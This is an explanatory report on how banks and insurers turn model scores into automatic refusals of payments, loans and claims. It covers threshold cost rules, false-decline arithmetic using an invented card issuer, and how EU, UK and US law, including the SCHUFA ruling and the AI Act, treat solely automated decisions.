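# Automatic refusals in banking and insurance: thresholds, dispute evidence and oversight

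## How a score becomes a refusal

Banks and insurers often use a computer model to score each loan application, payment or claim. The score is a number that expresses how likely the case is to be bad, which means fraud for a payment, default for a loan and an invalid claim for an insurer. The firm also picks a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, for example from approval to refusal. An automatic decline is a refusal that takes effect without a person deciding the case. The term covers blocked payments, frozen accounts and denied claims as well as rejected loan applications.

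Firms that refuse customers automatically face three questions: which refusals they may leave to a system, how much of the reasons and evidence the refused customer can see, and who in the firm is responsible for setting the threshold at 0.30 rather than 0.40. The answers differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and they also depend on what is being refused. EU and UK data protection law, for instance, has a separate category for decisions with no meaningful human involvement. It helps to understand first how a score becomes a refusal.

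### One card payment

Take an invented card issuer, Alder Card, which handles a million payments a month. A thousand of them are fraudulent.

An Alder customer orders a $640 camera at 2.40 one morning from an online shop she has never used. The shop's request travels through the card network to Alder, which has perhaps two seconds to answer. In that time, Alder's system collects the amount, the type of shop, the hour, whether the device and the delivery address are new, and how the card was used yesterday and over the past year. It feeds this data to a model trained on old payments, each labeled by whether the cardholder later reported fraud.

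The model might well be a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. This was by far the most common type, making up 32% of the AI uses reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator.

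The camera order scores 0.34. If the score is calibrated, it is a probability, and about 34% of all payments scored 0.34 turn out to be fraud. Models do not produce calibrated scores automatically. A raw output of 0.34 may mean only that the payment looks riskier than nearly all others, so the firm's analysts have to compare past scores with what happened and adjust the scale until the two agree. Many commercial fraud scores go up to 999 instead of 1, and the familiar consumer credit scores give safer borrowers higher numbers. These differences matter little as long as someone in the firm can convert the score to a probability.

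Alder approves payments that score below 0.05 and refuses those at 0.30 or above. Payments that score in between fall in the review band and go to a person. The camera order scores 0.34, so Alder refuses it and the customer's screen shows "declined".

The customer is probably genuine, since 66 of every hundred payments like hers are. Alder refuses the payment anyway because it could lose the full $640 to a missed fraud, but would lose only a small fee and some goodwill by wrongly refusing a sale. That can be a sensible choice for Alder. Its calculation includes harm to the customer, such as a missed flight or embarrassment at a hotel desk, only if someone at Alder adds it.

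Payments in the review band pose a practical problem because no analyst can answer in two seconds. Alder approves these payments and queues them for an analyst, who looks at each within the hour and may ring the customer or block the card. Another issuer might decline the payment first and have the analyst look afterwards. That issuer can say with some justification that a person reviews every such case, but the decline is still automatic, because the customer has left the till without the goods before anyone looks at the payment. Many issuers also ask the customer, who knows whether the payment is genuine, to confirm it in an app.

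Fixed rules operate alongside the model. Whatever the score, Alder refuses any payment that uses a card its owner has reported stolen, exceeds the credit limit, or follows five wrong security codes. Rules can also help the customer, for instance by approving the monthly payment to a landlord. They are easy to explain, and a fraud team can add one in an afternoon when a new attack starts. But a rule gives no probability, so nobody can tell from the rule itself how often it refuses the wrong person, and a team that monitors only the threshold will miss the refusals caused by its rules.

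### Why so many flagged payments are innocent

A false decline is the refusal of a legitimate customer, payment or claim. The opposite mistake, for Alder, is missed fraud. Leaving the fixed rules aside, Alder's month looks like this:

| Score | Treatment | Payments | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.05 | Approve | 996,800 | 200 | 996,600 |
| 0.05 up to 0.30 | Send to a person | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
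| 0.30 and above | Refuse | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| All | | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Half of the automatic declines are false declines. Among all the payments that the system flags, including those in the review band, three in four are legitimate. The model is still good by any ordinary standard, because it flags 800 of the 1,000 frauds and only about one in 400 legitimate payments.

The trouble is that fraud is rare. Write *p* for the share of all payments that are fraudulent, *d* for the share of frauds that the system flags, and *f* for the share of legitimate payments that it flags by mistake. Then

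share of flagged payments that are fraud = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a vendor offers Alder a system that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, then out of a million payments the system would flag 900 frauds and 9,990 legitimate payments, so about 8% of its alarms would be right. If a tool with the same error rates screened loan applications in a market where 5% of borrowers default, about 83% of its alarms would be right. A refused customer can therefore learn very little from accuracy figures about how likely the refusal is to be right without also knowing how common fraud or default is.

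Based on the same 600 false declines, Alder can accurately say that it wrongly refuses 0.06% of legitimate payments, while a consumer group can accurately say that half the people Alder refuses have done nothing wrong. If false declines were spread evenly, a customer who pays by card 40 times a month would meet one roughly every three and a half years. An even spread is unlikely, however, and false declines will fall more often on people whose payments don't fit the model's patterns, such as travellers, night workers and anyone who has just moved house.

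Lowering the threshold stops more fraud but refuses more legitimate payments, and raising it does the opposite. The ratio also worsens as the threshold falls. Alder now refuses one legitimate payment for each fraud it stops. If it refused every payment scoring 0.05 or more, it would stop the 200 frauds in the review band but refuse another 1,800 legitimate payments, nine for each extra fraud.

### Credit, fraud and claims

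Card payments are the fastest case and in some ways the mildest. The same use of a score and a threshold affects people rather differently in other settings.

| | Credit application | Suspected fraud | Insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm refuses | A loan, a card, a higher limit | One payment, or all use of an account | Money for a loss, or approval for treatment |
| How fast | Seconds to days | A second or two for a payment; a freeze starts at once and can last weeks | Minutes for simple claims, weeks or months for others |
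| How reversible | The applicant can reapply or go elsewhere, though the house or car may be gone | A payment is easy to retry; a freeze can mean missed rent and wages out of reach | The insurer can pay late, but late treatment may do lasting harm |
| Who bears a mistake | The applicant if wrongly refused, the lender if wrongly approved | The customer and the shop for a false decline; for missed fraud the bank, the shop or the customer, depending on the law and the type of payment | The policyholder if wrongly refused; the insurer, and in time other policyholders, if wrongly paid |
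| Whether the truth comes out | For approved loans, over months or years; for refused ones, almost never | For missed fraud, usually when the customer complains; for a blocked payment, often only if the customer confirms it | Sometimes, after an investigation or appeal; many disputes turn on judgement |

The last row is harder to fill in than it may seem. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so it has outcomes only for the people it accepted. Over time it can become very confident in a threshold that it has never tested on the people it refuses. Alder is a little better off, because some refused customers will confirm that the payment was theirs. Even so, the table's figure of 600 false declines is exact only because Alder is invented, and a real issuer has to estimate the number.

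With claims, the outcome used to judge a score's accuracy may itself be somebody's earlier decision. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, includes one insurer's account of a tool by the vendor Cohere for prior authorisation, the approval that many US health plans require before treatment. The tool uses patterns in past requests that clinicians have reviewed to estimate the probability that a new request meets the test of medical necessity. It approves requests that score above a preset threshold. A score of this kind predicts what reviewers would have decided, so if past reviewers were too strict about some treatment, the score can be well calibrated to their decisions and still be too low.

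Firms tend to group account freezes with blocked payments, under fraud, and may use the same evidence and the same model to score both. But a freeze can leave a customer unable to buy food, whereas a blocked payment stops only one purchase. A threshold that is reasonable for blocking a payment could therefore be much too low for freezing an account.

### The three lines

Banks and larger insurers commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, known as the three lines. The first line is the business that takes the risk. At Alder this is the fraud team, which runs the model and proposes the threshold of 0.30. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, challenge the proposal by asking how many genuine customers it will refuse, who they are, and how the fraud team knows. Internal audit, the third line, checks afterwards whether the other two did their work.

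The arrangement exists because the fraud team has an interest in the outcome. Its monthly figures show fraud losses to the dollar, but false declines mostly go unrecorded unless the customer complains. Left alone, a team in that position will gradually refuse more.

It is harder to establish how well the challenge works in practice. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), a digest of a Bank of England paper on meetings in late 2025, reports that cautious second-line staff and traditional ways of checking models were slowing the deployment of AI. The delay may have been needless, or the staff may have been doing their job, and the digest gives no way to tell which. It does suggest that the second line in UK finance has some power to hold a system back.

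### How common full automation is

The official surveys cover AI, but none of them counts refusals. Their headline numbers are low, and they leave out much of what happened to the woman with the camera.

The newest UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), again a joint survey with the FCA, which appeared on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked detailed questions about AI agents, meaning software that can plan and carry out tasks. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. The uses overlap. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of the firms, acted within predefined rules at 46%, and needed human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with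 little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes or planned to in the coming year.

Fraud models with thresholds were in use long before autonomous agents, which are fairly new. A bank could block thousands of payments a day with such a model and truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents.

The 2024 survey came closer because it covered automated decisions in general. The Bank of England found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. (This 2% is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.) A "semi-autonomous" group fell in between, made up of systems that make a range of decisions alone but involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Alder's system belongs in this group because it sends 2,000 doubtful payments a month to analysts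 and refuses 1,200 with no analyst involved. The 2% would therefore include none of those 1,200 refusals. Counting uses also gives a tool that summarises meetings the same weight as one that screens every card payment in the bank. A third of the firms in the survey used AI to detect fraud.

In October 2024, sixteen states sent US health insurers an NAIC survey asking what percentage of their AI-assisted decision-making runs with no human intervention. Replies were due in January 2025, and 93 companies took part. Of the 84 answers the NAIC tabulated, 54 were zero, another 27 were 5% or less, and three were 20% or more, including two of 75%. One respondent called the question very poorly worded and asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The objection is fair, because a company that automates many trivial steps and one serious one could defend almost any percentage. The survey's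 definition of AI also excluded ordinary algorithms that follow preset rules, so an insurer whose rules reject claims automatically could still have answered zero.

The health survey clearly shows an imbalance between approvals and denials. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, counted the companies that were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorisation requests. Of the 76 that sell individual plans, 52 reported this for approvals and 9 for denials. The NAIC report's statement that 12% of companies "use" AI to deny such requests is based on those nine, and it overstates use because some may only have been exploring the idea. Several insurers told the NAIC that their vendors may automate only approvals and that a person makes every denial. At these firms, the threshold determines whether a request is approved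 quickly or waits for a human decision.

Car insurers reported the same pattern earlier. In the NAIC's 2022 survey of 193 companies, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*, 96 used AI to inform the staff who settle claims, 9 used it to approve claims, and none used it to deny them. The survey is now four years old, and a model used only to inform adjusters may still influence the outcome.

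The gap is wider for the European Union. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, which produces text and images, mostly in trials. The law firm DLA Piper notes that 84 of the 957 uses in the survey involved agents, mainly at an early stage. Insurers don't need generative AI to score claims for fraud, so one could refuse claims by score every day without those refusals appearing in the survey.

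## Which refusals may be made without a person

A bank or insurer that wants to automate a refusal has five questions to answer, and it saves work to take them in this order:

1. Does the system make a decision about a person, or does it only carry out something a human has already decided?
2. Does the decision change the person's legal position, or affect her about as seriously as that would?
3. Is it solely automated, with no meaningful human involvement (review by someone with the information, training, time and authority to change it)?
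4. If so, does the law offer an exception, or set a condition that the firm can meet?
5. Does a rule for that sector forbid it anyway?

EU and UK data protection law has special rules for decisions that are both significant and solely automated. Those rules don't cover other refusals, though sector rules may. US law relies mostly on sector rules.

### The European restriction

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in 2023 that this is a prohibition in principle, which nobody needs to invoke, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* A lender that refuses loans automatically without a valid exception is therefore breaking the law even if no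 applicant complains.

A firm may automate the decision only if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the customer ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. For sensitive data such as health records, the firm needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Life and health insurers usually face this stricter test because they can hardly assess an applicant without health data.

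Refusing credit is clearly significant enough. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, show that it is the type of decision Article 22 covers (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A declined card payment is harder to classify. The woman with the camera can probably use another card, and one lost purchase isn't usually comparable to a refused loan. A traveller whose only card fails at a hotel desk at midnight has a stronger case that the refusal is significant, as does a customer whose frozen account holds her wages, whose case is stronger than the traveller's.

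Most lenders would like to rely on the contract exception, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". On a strict reading, an automated decision is not necessary if a human could have taken it. Alder Card could meet that test, since no human can answer a shop in two seconds. A mortgage lender that takes a week over each application would struggle, because it could employ people to read the applications. Consent is also difficult to rely on, because it has to be free, and an applicant who must accept the automated route or go without a loan has little choice.

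Article 22 has no general exception for fraud. The recitals mention fraud prevention as something a law may authorise. A bank that freezes accounts automatically should therefore be able to name the law it relies on or show that the freeze is necessary for its contract with the customer.

### When the score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, a company that calculates them from the payment records it collects. SCHUFA, the best-known German bureau, argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The CJEU rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case.

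A consumer failed to get a loan because of his score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. He asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data, according to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

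The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behaved in practice. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the judgment as saying that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the credit bureau would fall outside Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not built.

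The ruling means that a bureau needs its own exception. A bureau usually has no contract with the loan applicant, but it can argue that the lender's contract is enough, because the contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a" data controller (an organisation that decides how to use personal data). It would still have to show that automation was necessary for that contract. Germany's national law on scoring, section 31 of its data protection act, may not give bureaus an exception either. The law firm Michalsons reports that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring, and Mondaq's *CJEU decides on use of automatically generated scoring values* raises doubts about whether section 31 is compatible with the GDPR.

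The main lesson for lenders is that a process still falls under Article 22 if a clerk signs off whatever the score indicates. The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly", but refusing 97 of every 100 applicants who score below the threshold is surely "almost all". A lender that treats the bureau's score as one item among several, and approves a third of low scorers, is probably outside Article 22. The position between these two cases is unclear. Whether a bureau's score is a decision depends on how its clients use it, so a careful bureau will ask them.

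The same reasoning could extend to a vendor that sells fraud scores to Alder. This is an inference, because the CJEU ruled only on credit bureaus' scores of a person's ability to pay. But a fraud score that triggers a refusal whenever it exceeds 0.30 is at least as decisive as a SCHUFA score.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted the article to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to settle what "necessary" means. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

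The member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted the larger change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presidency note from April, kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". It also kept the narrower clarification that a firm could rely on contract necessity even if a human could have made the decision. For the mortgage lender with a week to decide, this would remove the strongest objection to automating the refusal, and the applicant would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

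The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks between the institutions could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position. In its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. Lenders that automate refusals on the basis of the proposal are relying on rules that are not yet law.

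A separate Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July 2026, but it amends the AI Act and does not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The AI Act and its exception for fraud

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and lists them in Annex III. They include evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A firm may use a high-risk system, but the provider (the firm that develops it, which can be the bank itself) has to manage the system's risks, document and test it, and design it so that people can oversee it.

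The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. The Commission put the draft out for consultation in May and may change it before adopting it.

| Intended use of the system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring people for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Scoring people only for premium credit cards or holiday loans | No, because these are not essential services |
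| Spotting forged payslips or identity documents in loan applications | No, under the fraud exception |
| Screening for money laundering | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Assessing applicants for life or health insurance, or pricing their cover | Yes, even if the system can also detect fraud |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | No |

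Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's high-risk classification, which depends on what the system is for. A lender could avoid the restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR by putting a well-trained person in charge of every refusal, but its credit model would still be high-risk.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI omnibus, moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for everything on the Annex III list. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the trigger as a significant change to the design. Replacing a bank's credit model in 2028 would surely count as such a change, but moving the existing model's threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 may not, even though it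 could lead to more refusals than replacing the model.

The exception for fraud is hard to justify on harm alone, because it puts lighter duties on the model that freezes accounts than on the credit model. A wrongly frozen account can do more harm than a wrongly refused loan, and the bank will often tell the customer very little about why it acted. If Alder froze accounts as readily as it refuses payments, around half of the frozen customers might have done nothing wrong.

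High-risk status doesn't forbid automatic action or require a person to approve each output, so the need for speed does little to justify the exception. Its defenders usually start with speed because fraud systems have to act in seconds and a stolen balance may be gone for good. A better argument is that fraudsters adapt. A fraud team may retrain its model every few weeks to keep up with new attacks. If each important change required a fresh compliance assessment, customers would be exposed to the new attack until the assessment was finished. Borrowers' behaviour changes more slowly, so a lender can bear the delay more easily. Missed fraud also hurts customers, sometimes more than a freeze would.

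The insurance entry weakens this defence because it contains no fraud exception. Under the Commission's draft, a life insurer's risk model remains high-risk even with a fraud feature built in, unless that feature is really a separate system. Lawmakers evidently thought that insurers could look for fraud and meet the high-risk duties at the same time. They may have had good reasons to treat banks differently, but the urgency of fighting fraud does not adequately explain the difference.

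The draft also leaves unclear how far the exception extends, a question DLA Piper (2026) raises. The Commission writes that a system whose main purpose is fraud detection stays outside the credit entry even if its output feeds into a creditworthiness assessment. Elsewhere, it treats several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting up a system. Suppose a lender's fraud model gives an applicant a suspicion score of 0.2, too low to prove anything, and the credit model uses that score to refuse her. The fraud model seems exempt under the first passage but part of a high-risk system under the second. The final guidelines should clarify which passage applies.

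On balance, the exception makes sense for a block that lasts minutes but is hard to justify for a freeze that lasts weeks. Deleting it would do little for people with frozen accounts, because the entry covers creditworthiness, which a model that looks for stolen cards doesn't assess. Annex III is an exhaustive list, so covering these models would require a new entry for cutting people off from their accounts. Health insurance claims would also need a new entry, because the draft covers systems used to set premiums but not those used to refuse payment for an operation.

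A customer in the EU whose account is frozen can still invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, because its protection depends on how the decision affects her, not on what the bank calls its model.

### The United Kingdom: a rule or an evaluation?

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this part of it by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. A UK lender no longer needs to prove that automation is necessary before it refuses a loan by score, but it must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a person intervene if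 she asks.

Sensitive data is the main exception. A firm that uses it in a significant automated decision must have explicit consent or meet a substantial public interest condition. If the firm relies on the public interest condition, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. UK life and health insurers therefore gain much less from the reform than lenders.

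A second restriction, which affects fraud teams, is that firms can't rely on a "recognised" legitimate interest for significant automated decisions. The 2025 act created a list of these interests, including preventing crime, and a firm relying on one can skip the usual weighing of its interest against the effect on the person. A bank that freezes accounts by score therefore needs another legal basis, and if it chooses ordinary legitimate interests, it has to do the weighing.

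The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, so the draft deserves attention even where its wording may change.

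The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) distinguishes a decision from the application of a simple rule. A business may decide in advance which payment cards it accepts. When its system rejects the wrong kind of card, a human has made the decision and the system has only carried it out. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose system does make a decision, because it assesses a person on their rental history, landlord ratings, payments and behaviour and then allows or prevents the lease.

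A score threshold combines a mechanical rule with an evaluation of the customer. Someone at Alder chose 0.30, and comparing 0.34 with 0.30 is as mechanical as rejecting a card the shop doesn't take. But the 0.34 comes from evaluating the customer's device, habits and past payments, and the rule can't be applied without it. Together, the score and the threshold amount to a decision about her. The ICO's other examples support this reading. It finds no meaningful human involvement when a bank's algorithm decides on a higher credit limit and nobody reviews the case unless the customer objects. It adds that designing or building a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. Choosing a threshold seems to be part of the design.

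Most of Alder's fixed rules involve no judgement about a person, such as refusing a card that its owner has reported stolen. The difficult cases are rules that infer something about a customer, as a model would. For example, an analyst might write a rule to refuse any payment above $500 from a new device between midnight and five in the morning. A human has set every part of this rule, yet it infers from several facts about a customer's behaviour that she is probably a fraudster. Old-fashioned credit scorecards raise the same problem. They assign points for income, missed payments and so on, and although a clerk could add up the points by hand, the scorecards clearly evaluate the applicant.

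It makes more sense to ask whether the system reaches a conclusion about the person, such as how risky she is, than whether a human wrote its rules. If only the second question mattered, a lender could convert its model into a few hundred rules and fall outside Articles 22A to 22D without changing a single outcome. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the draft similarly, as covering systems that evaluate information about a person and pass judgement. The final guidance could usefully include an example with a long list of rules, since many fraud teams work that way.

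The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect. It says that an automated decision to freeze a bank account over potential fraud *can* also be significant, because it affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects elsewhere. The cautious wording reflects the ICO's view that significance depends on context. A two-hour freeze is an annoyance on a rarely used account but could be a disaster on the day a house purchase completes.

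The ICO would let a firm limit the safeguards to the second kind of case only if the firm can confidently separate the people who will suffer significant effects from those who won't. Alder refuses 1,200 payments a month and cannot tell which customers are standing at a hotel desk. If some of these refusals are significant, the draft points towards applying the safeguards to all 1,200. That is a heavy demand for card payments, and issuers will probably argue that a single declined payment is hardly ever significant. That argument is much weaker for freezes.

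### The United States: sector rules only

No US federal law restricts automated decisions in general. A lender may refuse a loan based on a score without anyone reviewing the application, and federal rules on equal credit opportunity expressly provide for statistically sound scoring systems. The lender may not discriminate and must give the applicant its main reasons in an adverse action notice, but both duties also apply when a loan officer refuses. Payment law likewise lets customers dispute electronic transfers regardless of whether a person or a model made the bank's decision.

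Many state privacy laws let people opt out of profiling that leads to significant decisions. These laws largely exempt banks, or the data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so they rarely help a refused borrower. The clearest bans on automatic refusal are in some states' laws on medical claims, which require a clinician to make the denial. An American bank therefore needs to spend little time on most of the list that opened this section. It has more freedom to automate refusals than a European bank, but it also has less guidance on when a person should decide.

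### Automating part of the refusal

A firm can automate only its approvals and send every proposed refusal to a person, as several US health insurers told state regulators they do. Customers who are approved still get a quick answer. This works well for loans and claims, where the customer can wait a day for a person to review a proposed refusal.

Approving some applications automatically and sending the rest to a person has two weak points. First, if the reviewer agrees with the score almost every time, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the score is still the decision. Second, if approvals take a minute but other applications wait three weeks for review, the system has in effect refused a borrower who needs a car by Monday, whatever a person decides later.

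Automating only approvals isn't enough for card payments or suspected account takeovers, where the money could be lost before a person reviews the case. There the firm can automate a temporary hold and leave the final denial to a person. The ICO wants human involvement before a decision takes effect, and a freeze affects the customer immediately, so a firm should assume that a serious hold needs its own legal basis and safeguards. The firm can make a hold less serious by limiting what it blocks. A bank worried about a stolen password, for example, could stop transfers to new payees while still allowing rent and supermarket payments.

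A firm of Alder's size can afford the staff. If Alder put a hold on the card behind each of its 1,200 refused payments and an analyst spent ten minutes on each case, the work would take 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. Alder's harder choice is what to do with a hold when the analyst is ill and nobody has looked at the case by the deadline. Some fraudsters will get through if the hold lapses, but keeping it in place means Alder has automated the final denial.

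## Setting the threshold and testing it before launch

A firm that is allowed to refuse customers automatically must choose the score at which it does so. Firms usually choose it by comparing the cost of refusing a customer they should have accepted with the cost of accepting one they should have refused. The calculation takes one line of algebra, but it is hard to agree on the cost figures and to find out what the refused customers would have done.

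### The cost rule

Write *p* for the probability that a particular payment is fraudulent, *M* for the loss from a missed fraud, and *F* for the cost of a false decline. Approving the payment costs *pM* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Refusing is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives

threshold = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The formula omits the overall fraud rate because a calibrated score already reflects it. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gave a more general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. Elkan pointed out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, as happened to the woman with the camera.

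Suppose Alder Card takes over a card business in the euro area that still relies on fixed rules and analysts, and wants to use a scoring model there. The business handles a million payments a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and each missed fraud costs €190 on average. Alder's fraud team estimates that a false decline costs €10, counting the lost fee, a phone call and the occasional customer who stops using the card. This gives a threshold of 10/(10 + 190) = 0.05. The complaints team objects that customers also miss trains, lose hotel bookings and spend an hour on hold. It includes that harm and estimates the cost at €60, which raises the threshold to 60/(60 + 190) = 0.24.

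| Per month | Refuse at 0.05 | Refuse at 0.24 | Refuse nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payments refused | 8,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Frauds stopped | 1,500 | 1,100 | 0 |
| False declines | 6,500 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Frauds missed | 500 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Total cost if a false decline costs €10 | €160,000 | €185,000 | €380,000 |
| Total cost if a false decline costs €60 | €485,000 | €255,000 | €380,000 |

If the €60 figure is right, a threshold of 0.05 is worse than having no model, even though the fraud team could accurately report that it had cut fraud losses by three quarters.

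### Whoever sets the cost figure sets the threshold

The two teams at Alder agree about the model, the fraud and the €190. They disagree only about the threshold, which many firms keep in a spreadsheet that nobody outside the fraud team has opened.

Anyone can calculate the implied cost of a false decline (*F*) from the threshold and the amount at stake (*M*): *F* = *M* × threshold / (1 − threshold). With €190 at stake, a threshold of 0.30 implies that a false decline costs €81, and 0.40 implies €127. A threshold of 0.05 implies €10, and risk staff can judge whether that is a sensible cost for leaving a customer stranded at a ticket machine, even if they can't judge the score itself.

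Alder's teams may not need a precise figure for the cost of a false decline. Lowering the threshold from 0.24 to 0.05 stops another 400 frauds, worth €76,000, but adds 5,100 false declines. The higher threshold is therefore better if a false decline costs more than about €15. Estimates of €40 and €60 would both lead to that choice.

Researchers often choose the cost ratio for convenience. *SecureBank* (2025), which proposes a security design for banks, assumes that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and warns that this is not a universal estimate for banking. It tests every score in a set of past cases as a threshold and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The chosen threshold caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and raised 34 false alarms, for a total cost of 684 units, 650 of them from the missed frauds. With calibrated scores, a ratio of 50 to 1 means refusing anything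 with more than about a 2% chance of fraud. A bank should consider whether that ratio reflects its own costs before using it.

A lender can also set the wrong threshold by counting the same money twice. Suppose a bad loan loses it 5 and a good one earns it 1. Refusing a good applicant forgoes that 1, so the lender should refuse applicants whose probability of default is above 1/6, or about 0.17. If it counts the 1 both as a gain from approving a good applicant and as a penalty for refusing one, the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 0.29. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the same starting point, the firm's position before it decides.

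### Costs that vary from case to case

The €190 is an average, and payments vary widely, so a single threshold of 0.24 declines too many small payments and too few large ones. If the loss from a missed fraud is the amount of the payment, and a false decline costs €60, the threshold should be 0.75 for a €20 payment, 0.09 for a €640 payment and 0.03 for a €2,000 payment.

Elkan's own card example is somewhat more realistic. Refusing a legitimate customer costs $20, refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value. With those figures, the threshold would be about 0.05 for the $640 camera and about 0.34 for a $20 purchase.

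Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that decides which orders to pass and which to send to an investigator. For an order of value *v*, they combine the profit margin *m*, the share of the value lost to a missed fraud *d*, the cost of an investigation *c*, and the cost of annoying an honest customer *f*. The system should pass the order if its probability of fraud is below

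(*vm* + *c* + *f*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

If a shop earns a 10% margin on an honest order, loses the other 90% on a fraudulent one, and an investigation costs $5 plus $20 for the customer's annoyance (illustrative figures, not Amazon's), the limit is 0.43 for a $50 order, 0.14 for $500 and just over 0.10 for $5,000. It never falls below 0.10, because the profit on an honest order also grows with the order's size. Butler and colleagues point out that simply multiplying price by probability would wrongly send nearly every expensive order to an investigator. A card issuer keeps a much smaller share of each payment than a shop does, so its limit can fall much lower.

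The harm from a false decline varies too, though firms model it far less often. If an issuer lowers the threshold for large amounts, then to be consistent it must also raise the threshold when it can see that a refusal would leave someone stranded, as with a payment at a hotel abroad at eleven at night. If wrongly freezing an account does €600 of harm and the loss at stake is still €190, the threshold for a freeze is 0.76.

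### What reviewers can add, and how many cases they can take

Besides approving or refusing a case automatically, a bank or insurer can send it to a person. It then has to pay the reviewer, who will miss some frauds and refuse some honest customers.

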